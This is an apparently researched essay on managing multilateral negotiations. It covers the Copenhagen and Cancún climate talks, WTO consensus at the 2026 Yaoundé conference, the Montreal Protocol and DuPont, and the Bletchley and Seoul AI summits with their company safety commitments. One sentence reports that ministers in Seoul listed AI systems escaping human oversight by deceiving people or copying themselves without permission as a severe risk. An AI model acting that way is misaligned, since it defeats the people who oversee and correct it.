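Kai Monheim has used this comparison most extensively. In *The management of multilateral negotiations* (2015), he attributes the failure in Copenhagen partly to poor management by the Danish hosts and the convention's secretariat, and treats the changed practice in Cancún as a major factor in that meeting's success. His article *The ‘power of process’* goes further, arguing that power and interests stayed largely constant between the two meetings, so management explains much of the difference.

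He calls one of his mechanisms constructive arguing. Organisers can get delegations to explain the interests behind their positions, instead of just stating positions and trading concessions as in ordinary bargaining. For instance, a delegation may reject international inspection of its emissions cuts because it worries about losing control over its energy policy. Once the others know this, they can offer to let it write its own reports, which they would only comment on, and it might accept.

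The comparison is appealing because the subject and most of the governments were the same and only a year had passed. An article on LSE Blogs adds that the United States and all other major powers supported the final compromise at both conferences, which makes it hard to attribute the different outcomes to a change in their positions. A Global Policy review of Monheim's book found its argument persuasive and observed that few people would dispute that management can be decisive when states decide by consensus and their interests barely overlap. That overlap is important because without it there is no compromise for a chair to find.

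Other things also changed between the two conferences. According to the same LSE article, the later agreement was less ambitious, which made it easier for Espinosa to win support for the text. Her negotiators could also build on the accord, so the small group of leaders in Copenhagen had already done part of the work credited to Mexico. After the failure in Copenhagen, many delegates in Cancún feared that a second one would end the UN process, which made them more willing to accept a compromise, whoever was in the chair.

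Monheim's other cases have the same problem. His thesis, *The 'power of process'* (2013), also pairs the failure in Seattle with the launch of a trade round at Doha two years later, and the failed biosafety talks in Cartagena in 1999 with the protocol that governments agreed in 2000. In all three pairs the failure came first, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better management from the shock of a recent failure. A pair in which a well-run success came before a badly run failure would help. Doha and the 2003 Cancún trade conference came in that order, but by then the developing countries were much better organised, so their bargaining power had changed as well.

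His measure of success is also a poor guide to fairness. Doha counts as a success because it produced an agreement, even though 20 developing countries had asked in vain beforehand for changes to the draft. The climate cases are more encouraging. The number of objectors fell from several to one after Mexico consulted them, which is some evidence that consultation won real acceptance. How talks are managed can probably decide the outcome when the main powers are already willing to agree and the remaining objections are partly about procedure, but it is uncertain how much of the difference in outcomes it explains.

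### Consensus at the WTO in 2026

After a July 2024 retreat with 122 participants, the chair of the WTO General Council, Petter Ølberg, reported in *Takeaways and Follow-up Suggestions from the 8 July Retreat* (2024) that members overwhelmingly wanted to keep the consensus rule. He also reported that they found Green Rooms useful, as long as no one was unfairly excluded. He suggested providing rooms where other delegations could listen in, and asked members that object to explain why.

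The latest ministerial conference, in Yaoundé in March 2026, shows how little this has helped. According to the South Centre's *Analytical Note on Implementation of Consensus in MC14 Preparations* (2026), the chair had planned for a minimal declaration and, if members could not agree even on that, a statement on his own responsibility, which needs no consensus. The conference closed without an overall declaration or agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026), so the fallback was needed. In his closing statement, the chair recommended that members continue the work in Geneva.

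The main dispute concerned a 28-year-old ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. In the USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the American government says that 164 members agreed to extend the ban to the end of 2030 but Brazil and Turkey blocked them. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) puts more of the responsibility on the United States, which first wanted a permanent ban and would not settle for the renewal of about two years that Brazil was prepared to accept. Both accounts can be accurate, since each side rejected a different proposal.

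Two members held out against 164 here, but this is weaker evidence against Steinberg than it seems, because Brazil is a large economy and the extension was not part of a package that it badly wanted. The threat of losing access to the US market has probably weakened too. The United States concluded the Uruguay Round by making that access conditional on membership of the new WTO. By 2026 it was trying to impose tariffs on its major trading partners anyway, according to Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). WTO members' access was therefore less secure, so they had less to lose.

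Some governments have responded by going ahead in smaller groups. Sixty-six WTO members decided to apply their agreement on electronic commerce among themselves for the time being after a few other members kept it out of the WTO's rulebook, according to BusinessEurope's *14th WTO Ministerial fails to deliver key business priorities* (2026). Unlike the United States and the EC in the 1990s, they have not left the existing treaty, and a government that stays out of the new agreement keeps all the rights it had before.

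## The ozone treaty, where a few firms made most of the product

In the 1980s, a handful of chemical companies made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer. Governments limited these gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, one of the closest older parallels to an agreement on frontier AI. Unlike the governments behind the e-commerce agreement, its negotiators made it costly to stay out.

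CFCs cooled refrigerators and cars, propelled aerosol sprays, helped make foam and cleaned circuit boards. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that the gases drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine is a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

### Which companies and countries made CFCs

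The American company DuPont was the largest producer. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In 1988 it still had about a quarter of world supply, worth $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The American government later gave each company an allowance for each gas, based on its past production and imports. For CFC-11, one of the two most common types, CustomsMobile's copy of the rules lists about 32,000 tonnes for DuPont, 23,000 for Allied-Signal, 22,000 for the American arm of France's Elf Atochem and under 2,000 for the American arm of Britain's ICI.

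The United States, Japan and the European Community (EC) accounted for about 90% of world production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Soviet Union made much of the rest. The 90% figure comes from the American negotiating mandate of November 1986, attached to chief American negotiator Richard Benedick's briefing, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987).

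American and European producers had different interests because the United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the global market as a result. European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols, about 137,000 tonnes in 1979, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985).

### The rival caucuses and the workshops of 1986

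Two groups dominated the early talks. The Toronto Group, made up of the United States, Canada, Norway, Sweden and Finland, had already restricted CFCs in aerosols and wanted other countries to ban them. The EC proposed a cap on production capacity, which would have let European plants use their spare capacity. Each proposal would have required little change from the side making it. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed governments to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

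At the last moment in Vienna, the United States and its allies introduced a separate resolution. It authorised the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to hold a workshop on the effects and costs of possible controls and then reopen negotiations, with 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. European industry opposed the resolution. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student paper that draws on Benedick's memoir, credits its passage partly to EC members Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands, and to pressure from UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba.

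The workshop took place in two parts in 1986, in Rome and in Leesburg, Virginia. Officials, scientists and companies could compare estimates and options without committing to a draft, which is much of what Zartman says pre-negotiation is for. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Benedick used the Leesburg session to persuade sceptical industry representatives that the threat was real and that an international agreement was worth pursuing.

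Formal talks opened in Geneva that December with about 120 participants from 25 governments. UNEP had expected more than twice as many governments. China and India did not attend, but five American industry representatives and four private environmental organisations did. The State Department's report on the session, *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (1986), also shows how a caucus can slow negotiations. The EC asked to postpone the February round until April because its ministers would not meet before 20 March.

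### Tolba's closed meetings

Tolba stayed out of the first two rounds. At the third, in Geneva in April 1987, he gathered a small group of delegation heads from the United States, Canada, Norway, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, Denmark and Belgium, plus the European Commission. They produced a nonbinding chairman's draft. According to an internal American memo, *Ozone Protection Negotiations* (Negroponte, 1987), nobody formally agreed to it. Canada and the Nordic countries thought it might be too weak, while the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union thought it might be too strong.

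The draft called for a freeze on CFCs, a 20% cut and then a further 30% cut, with two options for the last step. Under the first, the cut would happen only if a majority of parties confirmed it. Under the second, it would happen two years later unless two-thirds voted to stop it, which puts the burden on those who object, as a silence procedure does. If 30 parties were evenly divided, the cut would fail under the first option, which needs 16 votes in favour, but go ahead under the second, because its opponents would need 20 votes to stop it.

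Tolba's group met again in Brussels in June, and New Zealand also spoke for Australia this time. The State Department (1987) told the White House that Belgium and Denmark, both members of the EC delegation, privately supported most American proposals. The EC's spokesman still resisted, which encouraged Japan and the Soviet Union to resist too.

UNEP then circulated a text containing nearly all the American principles, although those three had not endorsed several of its main provisions. In the letter, the department acknowledged that UNEP's text would "undoubtedly be publicized as representing broad informal consensus", and it expected political pressure on other producers to build from there.

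The main terms changed little after April:

| Term | Chairman's draft, April 1987 | UNEP draft expected in July | Treaty, September 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on CFCs | Within 2 years of entry into force | Within 1 year | From July 1989 |
| First cut | 20% | 20% | 20% by 1994 |
| Further cut | 30%, by one of two voting rules | 30%, unless two-thirds object | A further 30% by 1999 |
| Halons (fire-extinguishing gases) | Undecided | Freeze, in brackets | Freeze |

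This supports the critics of small groups, if the test is whether a draft changes after it leaves the group. No developing country took part in either meeting, though few had come to the formal talks, and most of those had supported a protocol. The draft made some allowance for developing countries by including a grace period, but three years later they reopened the question of who would pay.

### How the producers changed position

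In the mid-1970s, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed they posed a significant threat, but argued against regulation in the meantime. In 1980 it helped found an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist new American rules. When scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss and the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulating, DuPont ended its research on substitutes.

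British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effect of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. On 16 September 1986 the Alliance dropped its total opposition to controls and urged the American government to work with other countries on "a reasonable global limit" on the growth of production capacity. DuPont waited for this announcement before revealing its own change of policy. In its position statement, DuPont supported a UN protocol, arguing that only cooperation among countries would be effective.

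This was still far from a phase-out, and the Europeans did not follow at once. They suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and accepted limits only if output could keep growing. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005).

In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, said the science did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, an international panel reported that ozone had fallen by up to 3% since 1969 over some populated parts of the United States and Europe. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs, but did not set a date.

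### Science, law or profit

DuPont presented its 1986 and 1988 decisions as following the science. The timing supports this explanation for 1988, when managers accepted the phase-out less than a week after the panel reported. The explanation fits 1986 less well, because scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole, and DuPont's modellers used assumptions similar to those in a report from the year before. The modellers' new finding was that CFC production was growing again.

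American law was a more immediate threat in 1986. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to regulate CFCs. A court order required the agency to propose a decision by May 1987 and make it final by November. NRDC says in *Clean Air Warrior* that the settlement gave it leverage, since without a treaty only American companies would face a ban. The group has an interest in saying so, but Benedick made the same argument privately in June 1987, when he called unilateral controls "the worst possible outcome for U.S. industry and consumers". The Senate had just voted 80 to 2 for a treaty with cuts of at least half.

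Maxwell and Briscoe add profit as a motive. DuPont earned little from the two most common CFCs and expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, in markets with fewer competitors. Customers would not pay those prices as long as they could buy CFCs, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. The article relies partly on interviews with DuPont officials, but its conclusion is more credible because it departs from the company's account. The article reports that those officials denied that expiring patents played any part. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, rules out a change of management as the cause.

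European producers had access to the same science and, Maxwell and Briscoe think, the same long-term interest in substitutes, yet they resisted a treaty for longer. They faced no American court deadline, which favours the legal explanation, but they also had large aerosol sales left to lose, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of law from that of profit. Profit probably explains why DuPont could accept a treaty, and the threat of regulation explains why it did so in 1986.

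Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to expert assessment. Joint scientific assessments made the risk harder to deny, and after 1987, panels that included industry engineers showed where users could do without CFCs. Parson's account explains why governments kept tightening the treaty better than it explains DuPont's first move.

Governments also had their own interests. White House economists found that inaction would cost far more than a ban would cost industry, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). The finding helped settle a dispute in which the Interior Department and the White House science office had opposed deeper cuts. A government that expected to lose from a treaty might have used its companies' objections as an excuse.

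### Clauses for unequal stakes

The negotiators first had to decide how much of the world the treaty must cover before it took effect. UNEP's July draft set the threshold at 60% of production or consumption. When the last round opened in Montreal in September, the United States proposed a much higher threshold that would have given a veto to any country with at least 10% of production. American officials said they wanted to protect their industry from competitors outside the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* reports that the Soviet Union supported the proposal at a private meeting of delegation heads, while Canada, France and others opposed it. New Zealand's delegate compared the proposal to "basing votes at the International Whaling Commission on the size of your catch".

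The negotiators agreed that the treaty would take effect once it was ratified by 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The State Department told President Reagan that American ratification was "necessary" for entry into force. Under that rule, this was strictly true only if the United States accounted for more than a third of the total. If its share was smaller, the treaty could have taken effect without it, but only if nearly all the other large consumers had joined.

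Limits on trade with non-parties reduced the need for a higher threshold, because they protected early joiners from outsiders. According to the State Department's *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a cable to American embassies, parties would ban CFC imports from non-parties, and later imports of products containing CFCs. They might also restrict products made with CFCs, such as electronics, and could not finance CFC production in non-parties.

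According to the cable, Tunisia planned a plant to supply its region. Suppose the plant would earn 8 a year, 6 of it from exports to countries that joined the treaty, and would cost 5 a year to run. If Tunisia stayed outside the treaty, the plant would make a profit of 3 without the trade ban and a loss of 3 with it. Treaty members could shut a country out of their markets, even though they couldn't keep it from benefiting from a healthier ozone layer. American embassies had instructions to cite the shrinking market when arguing against new plants.

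Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay the controls for ten years. American officials had worried that the concessions under discussion could double the global production ceiling if countries used them in full. They also worried that developing countries would form a voting majority, so they pressed for weighted votes. UNEP's July draft accordingly required any change to the cuts to have the support of parties that accounted for at least half of consumption.

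The trade limits and the grace period were not enough to persuade China and India to join. Both had large home markets, so losing exports would hurt them less. Their share of consumption in 1986 was small enough that the treaty could enter into force without them, but their future growth could undo its effect. Developing countries also argued that they had not caused the problem, since industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs.

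In London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Chemical manufacturers and environmental groups joined the closed sessions that prepared the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The fund compensated producers in developing countries for lost revenue and early plant closures. C2ES's *Technological Change in the Production Sector under the Montreal Protocol* (2015) describes how part of the money in China went into a new plant to make a CFC substitute. The large chemical companies also protected their position because governments refused to make technology licensing mandatory.

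### How far the comparison with AI holds

CFCs had existing or prospective substitutes, so DuPont could give up a product that earned little and sell another to many of the same customers. Those customers hardly noticed the price because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. A frontier developer has no comparable replacement for a more capable model. A developer ahead in safety testing might still gain from a rule requiring it, and its rivals would probably suspect its motives, as the Europeans suspected DuPont's. But a limit on training would restrict the product that developers most want to improve.

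Even with CFCs, governments relied on companies to find substitutes. Falkner notes that governments never seriously considered setting up their own research programmes for this, and calls the companies' resulting influence "technological power". Frontier developers have similar power wherever governments depend on them to say which tests and safeguards are feasible. Governments could reduce this dependence by building their own testing capacity, which would probably be easier than inventing a new refrigerant.

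CFC output was also easy to measure. Producers already reported it to a joint industry count, whose participants are listed in UNEP (1982), and a regulator could give each company an allowance in kilograms. A tonne of CFC-11 does much the same damage whoever makes it. Compute is a rougher measure of what a model can do, and a developer can copy a finished model with very little effort, so compute allowances would limit risk much less reliably than CFC allowances limited ozone loss.

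The 1990 deal did not carry over easily even to another environmental problem. The United States rejected European suggestions that it set a precedent for global warming, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). One reason, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, is that a few producers stood to gain from CFC regulation while many users shared the costs, whereas preventing climate change would concentrate the costs and spread the benefits widely.

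CFCs had little strategic value, but halons had some, because armed forces used them to put out fires. An American cabinet paper of May 1987 records support for a freeze on halons without reductions, given their defence uses, and the treaty adopted the same terms. This is only suggestive, because the two groups of gases also differed in other ways. Still, if governments value frontier models for defence as well as commerce, they may find it easier to agree on reporting and testing than on cuts.

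## The Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023–2024

Governments also began their work on frontier AI with testing and shared evidence rather than limits. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. China agreed to the summit's main declaration but was not present for the agreement on testing. Six months later, South Korea and Britain held a second summit in Seoul, where 16 companies made their own written promises.

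### How Britain prepared the Bletchley Declaration

Developers were involved before Britain announced the Bletchley summit. In May 2023, the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that Britain could lead an international meeting on governing AI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). A parliamentary committee had proposed something similar in 2018. Sunak announced the summit in June and appointed Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, as his representatives to prepare it.

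Britain publicly set much of the summit's agenda and published reference documents before delegations arrived. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), it published five objectives on 4 September, covering the risks of frontier AI, a process for international cooperation, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and beneficial uses of AI. In the last week of October, it published a paper on what frontier models could do and a guide to safety practices for developers. Seven companies published their own safety policies on the same day as the guide.

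Countries agreed to the declaration on the first day. Sunak, the American vice-president Kamala Harris and other leaders held their closed session on the second day, so they did not negotiate the text there.

The bargaining over the wording is much harder to reconstruct. The fullest inside account comes from Clifford, who worked on the summit for ten weeks and had an obvious interest in presenting it as a success. He appeared before MPs a week after the summit. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records that he declined to describe the negotiations but said the definition of frontier AI had been contentious beforehand. Two other hard questions were whether developers should release their models openly and how far "safety" should extend beyond catastrophic risks.

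The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) matches the British agenda in its central paragraphs, where governments recognise a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and single out cybersecurity and biotechnology. But it also covers bias, privacy and fairness, which the five objectives did not mention. The phrase "existing international fora" appears four times, which would have reassured governments that did not want British summits to displace the United Nations. The signatories also note twice that their policies may depend on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Only the drafts could show whether other governments won these passages or the British drafters anticipated their demands.

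### Bringing China in

Sunak's invitation to China was unpopular in his own party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote asking him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Ritchie and colleagues report that Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, but did not know whether China would attend.

Clifford and some of his colleagues travelled to Beijing. In the ChinaTalk interview *Matt Clifford*, he recalled that the visit was more like "pushing on an open door" than anyone had expected. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI described the risks of AI, including models that copy themselves or help with biological or nuclear weapons, in much the same terms as Western safety researchers. He found China keen to send academics and companies to the summit as well as officials.

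Clifford attributed this partly to timing. American controls on chip exports seemed to be working in 2023, and China felt far behind. A country in that position gains little by staying away, so it has more reason to join a conversation about rules. Clifford doubted that even the "thin" Bletchley text would have been possible the following May, when Chinese developers were more confident. He said this before the Seoul summit that month, where China did not sign.

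That evidence supports the guess that China's growing confidence kept it from signing the Seoul text, but what the summit texts contained and who had written them probably mattered as well. China signed the next summit's declaration, in Paris in February 2025, only weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones. If growing confidence had kept China from signing in Seoul, it should have kept it from signing in Paris too.

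Carnegie Endowment (2024) credits Britain with acting as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. This is entrepreneurial leadership in Young's sense, even though Ritchie and colleagues describe Britain as lacking America's influence over the industry, the European Union's market power and China's economic weight. Carnegie was not a detached observer, however, because its staff had worked behind the scenes with the British government on parts of the summit, according to *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* by Cuéllar (2023), its president at the time.

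### Two days and two groups

On the first day, ministers, companies and researchers discussed risks in mixed roundtables, and 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration. On the second day, Sunak chaired a meeting of ten governments, the EU and the main Western developers, while his technology secretary chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, including China. The ministers' meeting agreed to support a scientific report.

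Some MPs had understood from press coverage that China had refused to sign up to testing. Clifford told them there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had decided early on to limit a session on testing to "like-minded" countries. A report from before the event supports his account: Fortune (2023) quoted Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, as saying that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" certain sessions of that kind.

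The split let each group accept things it probably could not have accepted in a single meeting. Clifford argued that companies cannot properly test for the worst cyber and biological threats because only governments know enough about them. Allied governments could discuss such knowledge among themselves but were unlikely to do so in front of Chinese officials. The companies could consider opening unreleased models to their own governments and close allies, but would probably have found it much harder to agree if Beijing had been included.

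China and Western governments could both sign the declaration because nothing in it exposed Chinese models to foreign inspection. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the declaration had to stay "relatively high-level". Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reported that several of the Chinese researchers attending had signed a call for stricter measures than the declaration contained.

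Besides China, the 18 countries outside the testing meeting included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Their absence also allowed the ten governments that attended to discuss testing without bargaining over what poorer countries wanted in return, such as better access to the technology.

Clifford also gave a less convincing reason for leaving China out. He said that Chinese companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China, so they were "in two separate universes". This was roughly true of chatbots but not of models that anyone can download, such as those released by Meta, which took part in the testing meeting. In the later ChinaTalk interview, Clifford mentioned the argument that China would be much further behind without powerful open models.

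### What the testing agreement contained

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is an unsigned chair's statement of what the second day of the Bletchley summit concluded. Many descriptions of that day are stronger than the text. The statement lists the participants, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries", before and after release. They would share results with other countries where the model was to be used, if they could do so safely.

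This gives the home state the leading role, and for most of these companies that is the United States. A government whose citizens only use a model keeps its existing powers to protect them but gains no right to test it. The companies accept responsibility for safety testing, but the statement does not commit them to hand over a model, test for a minimum period or delay a release if the results are bad.

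Britain's summary of the whole summit goes further, recording that companies would support independent testing of the next versions of their models. Clifford went further still, telling MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments on tests before release. Cuéllar, who attended the closing session, wrote that 28 governments, including China, had joined the commitment on testing, but the official list of participants contradicts this.

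The vagueness mattered because companies had a reason to cut testing short. Clifford recalled that OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, when it had no serious competitor, and he expected much more pressure to release the next model early. Suppose two rivals each have a model ready and proper testing takes three months. A company that tests alone gives its rival three months of sales, but if both test, neither falls behind its rival. A joint agreement can solve this only if it specifies how long or how thoroughly each company has to test, which the Bletchley statement did not do.

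Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed to open their systems had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute pre-release access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeated the report. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2024 that his company did give the institute access to its model when the time came for tests, and that the institute ran them as quickly as a start-up would.

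As chair, Britain also recorded ideas that the participants had not agreed on. It did so in a summary that, unlike the declaration, did not need their consent. The summary lists eight subjects for later summits. Some participants had suggested that voluntary promises would eventually need a basis in law. Others had suggested that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, or should test models early in training.

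The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called both Bletchley texts relatively thin on detail and said it was legitimate to worry that great powers and very rich companies had dominated. Clifford said that in the summer the British team would have been satisfied with putting AI safety on the international agenda, and the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* agrees that concrete results were not guaranteed. By that standard Bletchley did well, mainly because it led to two follow-up summits, a report and an institute.

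### The Seoul texts and who joined them

In Seoul, the organisers put the different groups into separate documents from the start.

| Text | Date | Who agreed | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Agreed |
| Statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and leading Western developers | Not invited |
| Seoul Declaration, with a statement of intent on safety science | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not a party |
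| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | One company, Zhipu AI |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Attended but did not sign |

The same ten countries that attended the testing meeting at Bletchley backed the leaders' declaration at Seoul: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The group that had met for one session of the larger Bletchley summit had become a standing caucus. Its leaders promised to support safety institutes and encourage cooperation between them.

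The ministerial statement is more specific than anything China had accepted at Bletchley. In the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces all the governments' texts, ministers give examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. An AI system might meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted to develop proposals on where such risks become severe before the next summit, in France.

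Some of the small group's language from Bletchley also reappears in Seoul. In November 2023 the ten governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate the models developed in their countries. In Seoul, 27 governments recognised "our increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" for models developed in their jurisdictions. Seventeen of them had not been present when the earlier version was written. Critics of small-group drafting would expect a larger group to adopt wording in this way. Their case would be stronger if the 17 had objected without success, but there is no sign that they did. Governments with no frontier developer at home also gave up very little by agreeing, since the duty falls on those that have one.

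China sent officials, academics and companies to Seoul and joined the ministers' discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but it is not among the signatories. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* says the reason is unclear and suggests that Beijing may be reluctant to endorse arrangements it sees as Western. That explanation would fit, since the text carried over wording from a meeting to which China had not been invited. But a country's absence from the list is not always a protest. Brazil and Ireland had also agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and are missing from the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new.

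### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are open for signature. The first 16 signatories included nine American companies and others from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The five developers whose computing power was compared earlier all signed, or their parent companies did. Brookings thinks Beijing approved Zhipu's signature to test what would happen if it let Chinese companies join agreements that the government itself would not.

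According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, each company undertook to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it reduced them;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- refrain, in the extreme case, from developing or releasing a model whose risks it could not bring below them;
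- publish a safety framework covering all this before the summit in France.

The companies choose their own thresholds, so two of them can keep their commitments while treating similar models differently. Suppose tests show that both models give real help with a biological weapon to a trained biologist but not to a novice. If the first company set its threshold at help for trained biologists, it must add safeguards or hold its model back, while a second company that set its threshold at help for novices can release its model as it is. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model could then use the second company's.

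A company can also revise its approach if it explains the change publicly. It may withhold commercially sensitive information unless the benefit to society of disclosing it outweighs the harm. The only requirement on outside scrutiny is to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others are involved in checking the company's work.

The text gives a special role to a company's home government, defined as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Companies are to take their home governments' advice on thresholds where appropriate, and to share with those governments, or bodies they appoint, some details that are kept from the public. Britain helped produce the text, but most frontier developers have their headquarters elsewhere, so it gives Britain no particular claim on them beyond whatever role their home governments allow.

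The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments without saying who had drafted them. The best evidence of their origin is their resemblance to the leading companies' existing practice. Ritchie and colleagues say that the commitments drew inspiration from frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Companies had begun to publish such frameworks in September 2023. Participants at Bletchley pressed other developers to do the same, and in Seoul companies jointly promised to do so. The leading developers supplied the ideas, while the governments provided the occasion and some pressure. The promise therefore required little change from the companies whose frameworks had served as models and more from latecomers, as is usual when a safety rule is based on the leaders' own practice.

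Brookings, which discloses that Meta is among its donors, finds the commitments less specific than earlier promises to the White House on matters such as labelling AI-generated content. It also notes that the thresholds were new.

### How far the companies have kept their word

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. Four more companies had joined by early 2025, bringing the total to 20. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline, so at least eight of the 20 signatories were late. The 12 included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which used nearly three-quarters of the computing power of the five developers compared earlier. The record therefore looks worse when measured by number of companies than by computing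 power, although these three had frameworks before Seoul and would probably have published them anyway.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a report on discussions at the Paris summit, reports that developers' published frameworks often set thresholds for the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. Participants found it hard to compare different kinds of thresholds. One company may define its limit by what a model can do, and another by how likely serious harm is. Comparing the two requires estimating how much a given ability raises the likelihood of harm, and experts do not agree on how to do that.

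It is harder to judge whether companies act on their frameworks, because the commitments created no body to check. That gap remained in late 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists coordinated verification among the tasks ahead, so that others can check, compare and track how developers carry out their safety commitments. The World Internet Conference, which published the report, has many Chinese members, and its AI safety programme has a co-lead from the University of Cambridge. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries examined in the report had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Most governments would therefore struggle to notice a broken commitment unless the company or a journalist told them.

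The most demanding promise, not to release a model that remains too dangerous, is also the hardest to test. A company whose models never cross its own threshold may be careful, or may have set the threshold high. Outsiders could tell which only with access to the test results and the reasoning behind the threshold.

### Agreeing the facts first

Ministers at Bletchley also supported a scientific report, which would set out what experts knew about frontier AI rather than what governments thought should be done about it. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group, with an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. Britain had in mind the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments governments use as a common starting point.

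In the ozone talks, joint assessments had made the risk harder to deny. For AI, they had the further advantage that they required no secret information. Clifford expected governments to nominate mainly academics, which would allow all 28 countries to take part equally, whether or not they had a frontier developer. China could join this work on the same day it was kept out of the talks on testing.

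An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in time for the Seoul summit, where ministers welcomed its role in building shared evidence. The full report followed in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The Carnegie Endowment traces the plan for a United Nations scientific panel partly to this British-funded report.

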